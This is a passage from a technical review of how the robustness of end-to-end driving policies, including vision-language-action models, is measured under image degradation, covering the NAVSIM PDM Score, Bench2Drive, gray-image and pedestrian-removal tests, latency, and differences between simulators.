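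A second measure does the same with collision rates. The penalty is mild, since producing no usable path in one frame out of ten would worsen a model's result by only 10 percent. Dividing by the clean result also favors a model that was poor to begin with. If one model's path error rises from 0.4 to 0.8 meters and another's from 1.0 to 1.5, the first has the worse ratio even though its path is more accurate in both conditions. The collision ratio can also be undefined, because some models have no collisions on the clean images.

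RoboDriveBench perturbs nuScenes images with darkness, brightness, fog, snow, rain and motion blur, each at three severity levels. Five other tests change the text prompt, for example by deleting words or adding a passenger's conversation. The language-based models tolerated most of the image perturbations better than UniAD and VAD, two planners without a language component, but they were still not robust enough, according to the paper, and were vulnerable to altered prompts.

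### The PDM Score and the drop

The benchmark NAVSIM replaces distance from the human's path with a score for the quality of the plan itself. It takes a four-second plan, moves a simulated car along it while the other traffic follows its recorded course, and calculates the PDM Score (PDMS):

PDMS = 100 × NC × DAC × (5EP + 5TTC + 2C) / 12.

- **NC** (no at-fault collision) falls from 1 to 0 if the plan makes the car hit another road user through its own fault.
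- **DAC** (drivable-area compliance) falls from 1 to 0 if any part of the car leaves the road surface on which it may drive.
- **EP** (ego progress) is the distance the car advances along its route, as a fraction of what a reference planner considers safely achievable.
- **TTC** (time to collision) falls from 1 to 0 if the car comes so close to another road user that, at its current speed and heading, it would hit them within about a second.
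- **C** (comfort) falls from 1 to 0 if the plan accelerates, brakes or turns too abruptly.

A plan that makes 80 percent of the possible progress and is otherwise faultless scores 100 × (5 × 0.8 + 5 + 2) / 12, or 91.7. If the same plan brings the car too close to another vehicle, it scores 50. If it causes a collision or leaves the road, it scores 0, because NC and DAC multiply the rest of the score.

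The drop is a policy's average score on clean images minus its average on the same scenes with perturbed images. Suppose a policy scores 91.7 in each of 100 scenes. If a perturbation causes a crash in one scene and reduces that score to 0, the average falls by 0.92. The average would fall by the same amount if the policy drove safely in every scene but made 2.2 percentage points less progress in each, which a passenger would hardly notice. The drop alone therefore cannot be used to tell a crash from a slight loss of progress.

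The score can rank a more dangerous policy above a safer one. A policy that stays safe but halves its progress in every foggy scene falls from 91.7 to 75, a drop of 16.7 points. One that continues at full speed and crashes in a tenth of the scenes drops only 9.2 points. A car that braked smoothly and then stood still would score up to 58.3 with no progress. Judging whether a large drop in bad weather is a sign of danger therefore requires separate values for collisions and progress.

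### How released models compare

Fu and colleagues made the most thorough comparison so far of driving policies on perturbed recordings. Research groups normally publish each model with its own evaluation code, and some report the best of several sampled plans, chosen with knowledge of the correct outcome. Fu and colleagues found that choosing the best of six plans this way raised the scores of four of the five models they checked by 0.90 to 1.34 points. The scores of the five best earlier models on NAVSIM differ by at most 0.83 points, so selecting plans this way could by itself change their ranking.

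The GWMDriveVLA software runs ten families of vision-language-action model, plus one driving model without a language component, in their original form. On NAVSIM, the test covers 12,146 scenes from 136 recorded drives. Each model produces one plan per scene, and an invalid output scores zero. The software perturbs every raw image a model receives, before the model's own resizing and cropping. It applies nine perturbations, each at one fixed strength. The five main ones are blur, halved brightness, horizontal motion blur, strong JPEG compression and Gaussian noise, and the other four are fog, rain, snow and overexposure.

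The table below gives PDM Scores for six of the released models. If developers released a model at two stages of training, the table shows the score for the later one.

| Model | Clean | Blur | Half brightness | JPEG | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 90.71 | 87.34 | 90.18 | 88.81 | 88.21 | 84.94 |
| Qwen-Drive | 90.50 | 88.21 | 89.91 | 86.54 | 89.01 | 88.72 |
| WAM-Flow | 90.35 | 88.22 | 87.98 | 88.29 | 82.57 | 78.28 |
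| AutoVLA | 89.48 | 84.20 | 80.41 | 82.87 | 59.22 | 56.87 |
| OneVL | 88.93 | 86.98 | 88.18 | 88.05 | 86.19 | 86.13 |
| NoRD | 85.80 | 83.77 | 84.10 | 85.18 | 79.87 | 79.99 |

AutoVLA scores 89.48 on clean images, within 1.3 points of the leader, but falls to 59.22 in fog and 56.87 in snow. Qwen-Drive loses less than two points in either. AutoVLA also loses 9 points when the images are half as bright, while ReCogDrive-2B loses about half a point. The table doesn't show how AutoVLA fails in fog. A score of 59.22 could come from a policy that crashed or left the road in about a third of scenes, or from one that had almost stopped moving.

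Fu and colleagues ranked 11 models on clean images and again under each perturbation. In snow, 17 of the 55 pairs of models changed order, giving a Kendall's rank correlation of (38 − 17) / 55, or 0.38, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Rain reversed 11 pairs, fog 10, and noise and overexposure 4 each. Some reversals involve models that were practically tied on clean images. ReCogDrive-2B leads Qwen-Drive by 0.21 points on clean images, and its average varies by up to 0.18 when only the random seed changes. In snow, however, Qwen-Drive leads by 3.8 points, a gap that the clean scores did not predict.

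*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* compared the effects of snow, fog and changes in brightness on six planners, and snow again caused the largest average loss. Each test's author decides how strong the artificial snow is, so this doesn't establish that real snow is the most dangerous of the three.

Que and Yao's benchmark DriveDegrade, described in *When Does Corruption Break the Plan?* (WACV computer vision conference, 2027), measures how much degradation camera-only planners tolerate. Fu and colleagues chose their five main perturbations partly from the types that most damaged planning in DriveDegrade, so those five are not a neutral sample of what a car meets on the road. DriveDegrade tests only released models, which limits what it can show about why they differ.

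The PDM Score contributes some of the variation. Fu and colleagues sampled six plans per scene from their own model, DriveBase+, on clean images. In 153 of the 12,146 scenes, the best and worst plans differed by at least 50 points, and in 143 of those the two plans were never more than a meter apart. In one scene, plans within 46 centimeters of each other scored either about 87 or 0, depending on whether they crossed the edge of the drivable area. A perturbation that shifts a path slightly sideways can therefore reduce a policy's score for a scene to 0. This is sometimes justified, since 46 centimeters can separate a near miss from a collision, but in other cases the car would only have slightly crossed a boundary on a map.

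The score also doesn't measure whether consecutive plans are consistent, so if glare made the planned path jump from frame to frame, each plan could still score well. A newer version of NAVSIM measures this consistency as "extended comfort". On clean images, ReCogDrive-2B gets only 27.50 out of 100 for it, despite its PDM Score of 90.71.

### Policies that hardly use the camera

A policy that ignored its camera would have zero drop under every perturbation. This matters in practice because most driving policies also receive the car's speed and acceleration (ego status), and often a navigation command. On a straight road, a policy can predict the next few seconds fairly well by continuing the current motion.

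In about three quarters of the nuScenes validation frames, the car only has to continue straight ahead. A small network that received the ego status but no images matched the path error of planners that analyzed the whole scene. *Is Ego Status All You Need* (2024) then showed that such planners barely degraded when their camera images were blanked out, so a robustness test based on path error would have rated them excellent.

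Some later planners avoid this shortcut. In *Bridging Past and Future*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) removed ego status from their planner's inputs and still reported better nuScenes results than planners that used it. But many current models still use ego status. The version of DriveVLM in the RoboDriveVLM comparison receives the car's path over the previous two seconds, which image perturbations don't change. Part of the apparent robustness of such models to fog or darkness may come from that input.

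Fu and colleagues check for this with a gray-image test, which replaces every camera image with uniform gray. They call the number of PDM Score points the policy loses its visual reliance. DriveBase+ fell from 91.27 to 52.97, a visual reliance of 38.3 points. It kept more than half of its score without any visual information, so a PDM Score in the fifties is not evidence of half-competent driving.

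The test changes how some small drops should be interpreted. An early training stage of NoRD lost only 0.30 points on average under motion blur, compression and noise, the smallest such loss among the released models. But it also lost only 18.6 points on gray images, whereas AutoVLA and another of Fu and colleagues' models lost between 43.3 and 49.6. DriveBase+ lost 0.60 points under the same three perturbations, twice as much as the early NoRD. Dividing each drop by the policy's visual reliance gives the same result for both, a loss of about 1.6 percent of what the camera contributed. The same calculation makes AutoVLA's 30-point loss in fog look even worse, since it is between 61 and 70 percent of what the model loses with no image at all.

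More generally, a policy that relies more on its camera tends to lose more of its score when the images are degraded. Across seven pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), visual reliance correlated strongly with the drop in score, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. A small drop is a good sign only if the policy also scores well on clean images and depends on those images to do so.

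In the gray-image test, a network may respond erratically instead of falling back on its other inputs, because a uniform gray image is unlike anything in the training data. The test also measures only how much a policy relies on the image as a whole. A policy could lose 40 points on gray images because it relies on lane lines, even if it does not respond to pedestrians.

### Removing a pedestrian and changing the light

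Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, tested attention to pedestrians directly. They edited recorded frames with a pedestrian near the car's path in two ways. The first edit erased the pedestrian and filled the gap with a plausible background. The second made the whole image look like night by darkening it, reducing its color, and adding a blue tint and noise. A good policy should respond to the first edit if the pedestrian is in the way, and largely ignore the second.

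They checked the edits with a separate object detector. It found the pedestrian in every original image, in 8.5 percent of the images with the pedestrian erased, and in 89.9 percent of the night-style images. The darkening was still severe. Ignoring the tint, their formula turns a mid-gray pixel value of 0.5 into about 0.1, a loss of roughly five photographic stops. The halving of brightness in GWMDriveVLA is a loss of only 2.2 stops.

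The comparison uses two distances, each averaged over the first 2.5 seconds of the plan. F is how far the plan moves when the pedestrian is removed, and I is how far it moves under the night-style edit. Yang and colleagues calculated the ratio of the average F to the average I for six released policies: LTF, DiffusionDrive, DiffusionDriveV2, SimLingo, AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5. The ratio ranged from 0.23 to 0.47, so on average the night-style edit moved every policy's plan at least twice as far as removing the pedestrian did. Every 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio lay below 1.

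The night-style edit changes every pixel and the other edit only a small patch, so a larger response to the night-style edit is not surprising. Some response to darkness may also be correct, since a careful driver may slow down at night. But caution cannot explain why, under the night-style edit, DiffusionDrive planned to drive 37 percent faster, SimLingo 16 percent and LTF 12 percent, with plans that passed 24 to 47 centimeters closer to the pedestrian. AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 hardly changed speed. DiffusionDriveV2 slowed by 8 percent and kept slightly more distance. It was the only one of the six that also used lidar, a laser sensor that does not depend on daylight, but a single policy is too little evidence to credit the lidar.

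Interpreting speed also requires knowing how far each policy normally plans. DiffusionDrive's plans covered about half the distance the human drove, so they would still be shorter than the human's even if they were 37 percent faster. SimLingo's plans were already more than twice as long as the human's. SimLingo had learned to drive in a simulator, and Yang and colleagues attribute part of its behavior to the switch from simulated to real images.

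The weak response to pedestrians is arguably the more serious finding. Across the six policies and 246 scenes from Singapore, Yang and colleagues found 787 cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian in view would have come within a meter of where the pedestrian actually walked. Restoring the pedestrian moved the plan by at least half a meter and added at least half a meter of clearance in only 15 of those cases (1.9 percent).

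That figure does not estimate the chance that these policies would avoid a pedestrian on a road. The recorded car was stationary in most of the scenes, so Yang and colleagues told the policies that it was moving at 4 or 8 m/s. In those scenes, the stated speed contradicts any earlier frames that a policy reads. An open-loop test also captures only one decision, while a moving car would have many more chances to brake.

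The common measures detected almost none of this. Erasing the pedestrian changed the policies' path error by at most 7 centimeters. The policies' ranking by NAVSIM's newer score on all 783 Singapore scenes was unrelated to their ranking on the 246 scenes with a pedestrian nearby. AutoVLA ranked first on the full set and fifth of six on the smaller one.

To test whether such results carry over to a new place, Yang and colleagues wrote down seven predictions based on 88 frames from Boston before calculating any results for 148 frames from Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. Four predictions held, including that light affects a policy more than pedestrians do, which was true of all five policies that qualified for this test. The exact values were less stable, and only 60 percent stayed within the confidence intervals from Boston. A small test like this can apparently identify a weakness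 that a policy will also have elsewhere, but not how large it will be.

### Where in the image the damage falls

All the perturbations so far cover the whole image, but mud or a low sun may hide only part of it. A patch of mud that would be harmless over empty sky can hide a cyclist. In *Hidden Hazards*, Guo and Song (2026) separated the effect of degrading the image from the effect of hiding the hazard. They selected 691 nuScenes scenes with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist on the path ahead. In each, they placed artificial dirt or glare either over the hazard or at the same height on the far side of the image. The moderate dirt patch covers about a third of the frame.

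They ran the complete test on AutoVLA, and the table below shows the results for 688 of the scenes. "New" collisions occurred only with the damage, and "resolved" collisions occurred only without it. The last column gives the change in the distance the car planned to cover in five seconds.

| Condition | Collision rate | New | Resolved | Change in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16.1% | | | |
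| Clean, second run | 16.0% | 2 | 3 | +0.05 m |
| Dirt over the hazard | 20.9% | 39 | 6 | +0.64 m |
| Dirt elsewhere | 16.9% | 19 | 14 | −0.03 m |
| Moderate glare over the hazard | 19.9% | 34 | 8 | +0.07 m |
| Moderate glare elsewhere | 15.7% | 20 | 23 | +0.15 m |
| Strong glare over the hazard | 20.9% | 44 | 11 | +0.85 m |
| Strong glare, latest frame only | 16.6% | 28 | 25 | +0.87 m |
| Tunnel exit, latest frame only | 16.6% | 27 | 24 | +0.69 m |
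| Fog | 20.2% | 42 | 14 | +0.07 m |

The 16.1 percent rate on clean images is not a crash rate for normal driving, because every scene has something in the way, the recorded traffic cannot react, and the policy cannot replan within the five seconds. The differences between rows are more informative. Dirt over the hazard added 4.8 percentage points, while the same dirt elsewhere added 0.7, which could be due to chance. AutoVLA planned as if the hidden road were clear. Of the plans that collided only when dirt hid the hazard, 92 percent went farther than the plan from clean images, by 5.4 meters on average.

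Qwen-Drive instead planned to cover 1.1 meters less when dirt hid the hazard, and its collisions did not increase significantly. A score based on distance from the clean plan would have counted this sensible braking as a fault. A third model, Impromptu-VLA, planned to go farther, as AutoVLA did, but it had no collisions within its three-second plans, so the effect on safety remains unknown.

Guo and Song conclude that damage away from the hazard leaves the plan unchanged, but their results for Qwen-Drive include an exception. Moderate glare away from the hazard raised the model's collision rate by a significant 2.8 points, more than strong glare directly over the hazard did. Even for AutoVLA, the claim holds only on average. Dirt away from the hazard changed the outcome in 33 scenes, compared with 5 when Guo and Song ran the clean images twice.

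Clean earlier frames gave some protection. AutoVLA reads four frames from each camera, half a second apart. Strong glare in all four raised the collision rate to 20.9 percent, but glare in only the latest frame left it at 16.6 percent. The earlier images still showed the hazard. This protection can last only a second or two, because a car that keeps driving into the sun soon has glare in every frame. Even with clean earlier frames, the policy still planned to go almost 90 centimeters farther.

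To check the result in real darkness, Guo and Song added the same dirt to 1,040 scenes recorded at night. Covering the hazard instead of the far side of the frame raised AutoVLA's collision rate by 4.4 points and its planned distance by 2.75 meters. Qwen-Drive again planned a shorter distance, but only by half a meter, and its collision rate rose by 9.0 points. Slowing down when the view is blocked had been enough by day but was not at night. On 186 rainy scenes, the policies again changed their planned distance, but the change in collisions was not significant.

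The results for fog are a reason to be wary of any single benchmark. In GWMDriveVLA, fog lowered AutoVLA's score by 30 points and Qwen-Drive's by 1.5. In Guo and Song's main test, fog raised AutoVLA's collision rate by 4.1 points and Qwen-Drive's by 8.7, so Qwen-Drive was now the more affected. On a further 599 scenes that Guo and Song had set aside, fog had no significant effect on either policy. The reversal could be due to differences in the recordings, the artificial fog or the measures, or to Guo and Song's choice of only scenes with a hazard ahead. Until someone applies the same fog to both sets of scenes, robustness to fog can be claimed only for the benchmark on which it was measured.

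### What a robustness score should report

The average drop in plan quality leaves out most of what a safety engineer would want to know, but the engineer can get much of it from the same recordings.

A tester should first measure how far the plan moves under a change that calls for no reaction, such as mild noise or dimming that leaves every road user clearly visible. The comparison requires only the plan for the clean image, not a known correct plan. The tester should also record which way the plan moves, because a plan that becomes 10 percent faster in the dark is more worrying than one that becomes 10 percent slower. Each change should be tested at several strengths. ReCogDrive's 8-billion-parameter version lost 0.25 points under blur with a radius of 2 pixels, 1.67 at a radius of 4 and 4.41 at a radius of 6.

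That result means little unless the tester also measures how the policy responds to changes that should affect its plan. The gray-image test is a quick first check, and erasing a road user is a better one. This part of the test should also include strong fog or a blocked view, and count slowing down as a correct response. Here a tester should report planned speed and collisions separately, because the PDM Score combines them in a way that can favor a reckless policy.

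Benchmarks should count new and resolved collisions separately. In Guo and Song's test, the tunnel exit raised AutoVLA's collision rate by only 0.4 points, but it caused 27 collisions and removed 24 others. The outcome changed in 7.4 percent of scenes, about ten times as many as when they repeated the clean run. Some of these scenes were probably close calls, where a small shift in the path could cause or prevent a collision. An engineer can check this by looking at the 27 scenes with new collisions, but not if the benchmark publishes only the average.

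Every result needs a confidence interval based on whole drives. Frames from the same drive share a road, a time of day and often the same traffic, so 12,146 scenes from 136 drives carry much less information than 12,146 independent scenes. Fu and colleagues therefore resampled whole drives 5,000 times. The interval for DriveBase+ on clean images runs from 90.51 to 92.02, which is wider than the gap between the five best earlier models. Comparing two policies on the same scenes is more precise, because a difficult scene tends to lower both scores. DriveBase+ leads ReCogDrive's larger version by 0.36 points, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.60.

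The amount of data needed depends on the question. Yang and colleagues estimate that 14 frames are enough to establish that light affects a policy's plan more than a pedestrian does. They estimate that establishing whether a policy responds to a hazard at all takes between 57 and 1,326 frames, depending on the policy, because few frames require it to react. Rare failures require even more data. If a policy fails in none of n independent drives, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n. Zero failures in the 136 NAVSIM test drives would therefore still be compatible with a failure rate of about one in 45 drives.

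## What happens when a degraded policy drives in simulation

In a closed-loop simulation, a slightly wrong path moves the car off course, so the next image shows the road from the wrong position. The next command may be worse if the training data contain few such views. It may also be better, because a larger offset from the lane center is easier to detect. A tester can use simulation to see which happens without risking a real crash.

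### How steering errors add up

A common approximation treats a car as a bicycle. If the front wheels point δ away from straight ahead and the wheelbase is L, the car follows a circle with curvature

κ = tan(δ) / L,

and after s meters it has drifted sideways by about κs²/2. Take a constant error of half a degree on a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 meters. The curvature is 0.0031 per meter, so the car drifts 0.6 meters in the first 20 meters and 2.5 meters in the first 40. At 50 km/h, 20 meters takes 1.4 seconds. A car 1.8 meters wide in the middle of a 3.5-meter lane has 0.85 meters to spare on each side, and it would use that up in about 1.7 seconds.

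If the half-degree error instead switches between left and right with every image, 30 times a second, the car wobbles and ends up only about 1.4 centimeters off course after 20 meters. DAVE-2's training minimized the mean squared error, which is 0.25 square degrees in both cases, even though only the steady error takes the car out of its lane.

A working policy limits the drift from the constant error by steering back when the car is off center. If it corrects by one degree per meter of offset, the half-degree error pushes the car outward until the offset reaches half a meter, where the correction cancels the error. In general, the car settles at an offset of b/k, where b is the constant error and k is the correction per meter. If fog makes the lane lines fainter and halves k, the same error carries the car a meter off center and over the line. An open-loop test can easily miss this weaker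 correction, because human drivers stay near the center of the lane and the recordings contain few images that call for a correction.

The harm from a single mistake also depends on whether the policy recovers. For example, if a drive has 200 steps and the probability of a serious mistake is 0.001 at each step, a policy that recovers at the next step has an expected 0.2 bad steps. If it never recovers, every step after the first mistake is bad, and the expected number is about 19. For small probabilities, this number grows with the square of the length of the drive.

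*SteerVLA* (2026) describes such failures in a vision-language-action model. The model sometimes failed to recover safely after an early or aggressive lane change put the car in an unusual position relative to the traffic. According to the paper, this is likely because the training data came mostly from expert drivers, who seldom get into such positions. A moment of glare could cause the first mistake, and the policy might then fail to recover even after the images are clear again.

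### The Driving Score and the success rate

Many closed-loop tests of end-to-end policies use Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator introduced by Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Bench2Drive*. Each route contains a difficult situation, such as another car cutting in. The Driving Score for a route is

Driving Score = RC × p₁ × p₂ × …,

where RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes and each infraction contributes a penalty factor p. In CARLA's usual scheme the factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. The benchmark averages the result over all routes. The success rate is the percentage of routes that the car finishes in time and without an infraction.

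Because the factors multiply, the score shrinks exponentially with distance. A policy that hits one vehicle per kilometer and always reaches its destination scores 60 on a one-kilometer route and 0.6 on a ten-kilometer route. Short routes avoid this and make it clearer which situation caused a failure. They also leave less time for errors that accumulate slowly.

The Driving Score has a weakness similar to the PDM Score's. A car that stops halfway because it can no longer see the road scores 50, while one that drives on, hits another vehicle and reaches the end scores 60. Collisions and route completion therefore need to be reported separately here too.

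A planner with a larger path error can still drive better in closed loop, even when the images are clean. In *Bridging Past and Future*, Zhang and colleagues report that UniAD has an average path error of 0.73 meters on Bench2Drive and TCP-traj 1.70 meters, yet TCP-traj has the higher Driving Score (59.90 against 45.81) and successfully completes almost twice as many routes (30.00 against 16.36 percent). The form of the output also affects the results. TCP-ctrl, the version of the same policy that outputs control commands instead of a path, has a Driving Score of only 30.47.

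The comparison has some faults. Unlike UniAD, TCP learned partly from the internal features of an expert driver. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) also reports problems in Bench2Drive's protocol that can lead to large misinterpretations of driving behavior, and demonstrates navigation fixes on UniAD and VAD. Part of UniAD's deficit may therefore come from the test. But the general pattern is not limited to one benchmark. *BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also describes policies that score high on recordings but do not perform as well in closed-loop driving.

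### Noisy images and late commands

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* includes a small closed-loop test of severe Gaussian noise. Five models drove the same ten Bench2Drive routes with clean and with noisy images. (The paper's main subject is a method for adapting a policy while it drives, and the results below are without it.)

| Model | Driving Score, clean | Driving Score, noisy | Successful routes, clean → noisy | Routes with a collision, clean → noisy |
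|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 89.00 | 68.63 | 7 → 4 | 2 → 4 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 82.57 | 40.56 | 6 → 1 | 2 → 8 |
| TransFuser++ | 73.42 | 50.01 | 4 → 2 | 3 → 7 |
| DriveTransformer | 55.34 | 38.74 | 3 → 3 | 5 → 7 |
| TCP-traj | 54.56 | 52.14 | 2 → 2 | 6 → 7 |

Under noise, all five models lost points and had more collisions. As on recorded drives, scores on clean images did not predict how the models would rank with noise. SparseDriveV2 fell from second place to fourth, and TCP-traj rose from last to second while losing only 2.4 points. That small drop does little to recommend TCP-traj, because it already had a collision on six of the ten routes with clean images.

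The test supports the conclusion that severe noise impairs these policies in closed loop, but ten routes are too few to rank them. SparseDriveV2 fell from six successes to one, but if noise were as likely to help as to hurt, five changed routes would all go the same way about one time in 16. The rise in collisions, from two routes to eight, is somewhat stronger evidence.

Even an image with no corrupted pixels can harm driving if it arrives late. A slow data link or extra processing to clean up the image can cause such a delay. The standard Bench2Drive protocol does not account for these delays, because each command takes effect as if the policy had computed it instantly. In *SWIFT*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of delays by adding them to their own camera-based planner. While the planner computed, the simulated car kept moving with its previous steering, throttle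 and brake. The next decision began only after the delayed command had taken effect, so a longer delay also meant fewer decisions per second.

| Delay | Distance covered at 50 km/h | Driving Score | Successful runs out of 660 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0 m | 80.30 | 372 |
| 100 ms | 1.4 m | 75.62 | 344 |
| 500 ms | 6.9 m | 50.24 | 110 |
| 1,000 ms | 13.9 m | 11.32 | 6 |

The planner takes about 110 milliseconds per decision on the hardware used, so 75.62 is a more realistic score for it than 80.30. The test doesn't separate the harm of acting late from the harm of deciding rarely. A policy that decided ten times a second but always acted a second late might score higher or lower than the one in the last row.

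Stale images had much less effect on the same design in an open-loop test. On NAVSIM, Wang and colleagues withheld the live camera images so that the planner's newest visual information was one second old. Its PDM Score fell from 90.7 to 89.0, and with information two seconds old it was 83.8. The two tests are not equivalent, since the planner on NAVSIM still received the car's current motion and had been trained to anticipate the next two seconds. Still, a loss of under two points in one test and a near-total collapse in the other is a strong reason to test delays in closed loop.

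Wang and colleagues ran all 220 routes three times with different random seeds, which gives a rough measure of how repeatable the scores are. Without delay, the Driving Score had a standard deviation of 0.32 points between seeds. If the variation is independent from route to route, the score on a ten-route test would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and the difference between two such scores about 2.1. TCP-traj's drop of 2.4 points under noise could therefore easily be due to chance. At a delay of 500 milliseconds, the standard deviation between seeds rose to 1.66 points, about five times as much, so a struggling policy may need more repetitions than one that drives well. Repeating the same routes also doesn't show how a policy would perform on other roads. With 220 routes, the success rate of about 56 percent has a sampling error of roughly 3 points, four times the variation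 between seeds.

### Changing several conditions at once

Night driving usually differs from day driving in more than light. In their VISTA experiment, Mallak and Maalouf found nightfall and urban roads far more harmful than moderate rain. They also changed two or three factors at once, drawn from road type, season, weather, time of day and kind of road user. They ran 100 episodes for each test condition. Each episode lasted 200 steps at 30 images per second, or just under seven seconds, and counted as a success if the car reached the end without a failure such as colliding or leaving its lane.

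They explain the single-factor results by saying that city streets add clutter and hide parts of the road, darkness changes the brightness and noise of the whole image, and moderate rain leaves the main shapes visible. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for instance by adding only noise or only clutter.

A small vision transformer trained on rural roads on dry summer days succeeded in every episode under those conditions. Its success rate fell to 63 percent when one factor changed, 56 percent when two changed and 49 percent when three changed, so most of the loss came with the first change. A convolutional network's success rate fell to 41 percent with the first change and then stayed almost level. The policies that used pretrained image features succeeded in 82 to 90 percent of episodes whether one, two or three factors changed.

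The policy with features from the pretrained model BLIP-2 averaged 89.0 percent with one change, 87.6 with two and 89.8 with three. These averages don't isolate the effect of additional changes, because they cover five, seven and three conditions respectively and include different roads. They also hide a surprisingly low result on urban roads on a dry summer day, a single change from the training conditions, where the policy succeeded in only 60.6 percent of episodes. On urban roads it reached 80.7 percent in the rain and 84.8 percent at night.

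Better city driving at night or in rain is surprising. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may make important edges stand out at night. Another possible explanation is that VISTA's night scenes need footage recorded at night, which may show easier streets or lighter traffic than the daytime footage. With only 100 episodes per condition, a success rate near 60 percent is uncertain by about 10 points either way, which is too little to explain a gap of 24 points.

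Other pairs of changes seemed far worse together than apart. Changing from spring to summer and from day to night reduced performance by 81 percent, whereas changing from rural to urban roads and from day to night reduced it by only 28.6 percent. Mallak and Maalouf conclude that changes in season and time of day make each other's effects worse. However, the two figures probably come from different groups of policies, because a change from spring to summer can only be tested on a policy trained in spring. The spring-trained policy they describe learned from 5 recorded drives, compared with 14 for the main policies, and was generally weaker. The contrast may therefore be due as much to the training as to the combination of conditions.

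Even so, a tester can't reliably calculate the effect of combined changes from their separate effects. Nightfall and urban roads each reduced performance by about 31 percent. If those losses were independent, the combined loss would be 52 percent, but the measured loss was little more than half of that. The five factors allow 96 combinations, and running 100 episodes of each would take about 18 hours of simulated driving. That is practical for a fast policy, so the main obstacle is finding recordings of every combination. The tester should then publish the result for each condition, since an average over "two changes" depends on which conditions are chosen.

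Each episode lasts only seven seconds, which gives a policy little time to leave its lane. The BLIP-2 policy succeeded in 88.5 percent of episodes on average. If its chance of failure were constant, it would get through a full minute only about a third of the time. This is a rough estimate, because failures probably cluster at difficult places, but it suggests that such a score is far from acceptable driving.

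The same policy needs about 2.4 seconds to process an image. At 30 images per second, the simulation would advance about 70 steps before the first command was ready, so the simulator must have waited for it. Given what a one-second delay did on Bench2Drive, this policy would probably be useless on a moving car unless engineers made it much faster. The policy using DINO, a smaller pretrained model, averaged 84.0 percent and needs about 40 milliseconds per image.

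A vision transformer that used 16 frames had an average success rate of 49.2 percent in unfamiliar conditions, compared with 57.2 percent for one that used a single frame. Earlier frames did not help here, although they had helped AutoVLA with a flash of glare. The 16-frame model's design may be at fault, since its success rate was just 61 percent in familiar conditions. But night also darkens every frame, so the model has no clean earlier view to use.

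### Lane keeping in two simulators

Lambertenghi and colleagues tested their library of image perturbations on a version of DAVE-2 that controls both steering and speed. They trained it separately in two simulators, Udacity's and one built around the Donkey Car, a radio-controlled car at 1:16 scale. In each simulator, the policy drove ten roads at each of a perturbation's five severity levels, for 50 runs per perturbation. A run failed if the car left its lane or took longer than 200 seconds.

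They also measured steering jitter, the rate at which the car's distance from the lane center changes, relative to lane width. The table shows some of the results, in percent. The jitter figures cover only successful runs.

| Perturbation | Udacity success | Udacity jitter | Donkey Car success | Donkey Car jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 2.8 | 100 | 2.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 86 | 44.8 | 98 | 9.4 |
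| Photon noise | 100 | 9.4 | 98 | 9.0 |
| JPEG artifacts | 66 | 38.8 | 98 | 4.8 |
| Motion blur | 84 | 46.0 | 94 | 8.6 |
| Brightness | 92 | 12.2 | 96 | 10.4 |
| Contrast | 90 | 16.4 | 52 | 13.8 |
| Frosted glass | 70 | 11.6 | 94 | 7.8 |
| Fog | 54 | 10.6 | 90 | 11.6 |
| Snow | 30 | 13.8 | 96 | 10.2 |

In Udacity's simulator, Gaussian noise made the car swerve about 16 times as much as normal, but it left the road in only 2 of 50 runs. Fog caused far less swerving but sent the car off the road in 23 runs. This is consistent with noise producing errors that alternate and mostly cancel, while fog produces errors that persist. The evidence is indirect because swerving data are missing for the runs in which the car left the road. Still, it suggests that neither swerving nor staying on the road is a sufficient measure on its own.

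Failures also differ in how dangerous they are. In Udacity, the car ran out of time in 16 of the 17 failures with JPEG artifacts and in all 8 with motion blur. In all 35 failures in snow, it left the road. A car that creeps along or stops is sometimes a hazard, but it is usually less dangerous than one that leaves the road at speed.

A perfect success rate can also hide a dangerous change. With photon noise, the policy completed all 50 runs in Udacity, but its average time to finish the same ten roads fell from 96.8 to 50.2 seconds, so the car drove nearly twice as fast. The time fell by about as much in the Donkey Car simulator. The higher speed causes no failure on an empty road, but it could put a pedestrian at risk.

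The most damaging perturbations differed between the two simulators. Snow was among the worst in Udacity and nearly harmless in Donkey Car, and the reverse was true of contrast. A developer who tested in only one simulator would therefore have set out to fix the wrong weakness for the other. Lambertenghi and colleagues think the difference probably comes from how the cars move. Udacity's simulator models wheel friction, while Donkey Car's calculates the new position directly from the commands. This could explain why perturbations do more harm overall in one simulator, but it doesn't readily explain why their ranking changes. The two policies had also learned from different scenery, and one may have relied on colors or edges that the other did not need.

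In a second experiment, they changed the simulated weather and light in Udacity instead of editing the image. The policy now drove a set of roads, some very unlike those in its training, and succeeded on 64 percent of the set in normal conditions. The rate fell to 57 percent at dawn, 42 in rain, 35 in snow, 21 in each of two night settings and 14 in fog. Rain reduced this policy's successes by about a third, much more than the 7 percent that Mallak and Maalouf measured. The harm from rain clearly depends on how the simulator models it and on the policy.

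The published success rate for the darkest setting is 5 percent, but the same table lists only seven failures, which would make the rate about 50 percent. If the failure count is right, the policy did better in the darkest setting than in two lighter ones. Darkness alone would then not predict difficulty well, perhaps because the color of the sky or the contrast of the lane lines mattered more.

### How far to trust the simulated light and camera

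A real camera raises its exposure time and gain in the dark, which brightens the image and adds grain. If the simulated camera does not do the same, a policy can fail in a simulated night because the image is darker than any the car's camera would produce, or succeed because the image lacks grain. A simulator without automatic exposure also omits the badly exposed first frames that make a tunnel exit difficult.

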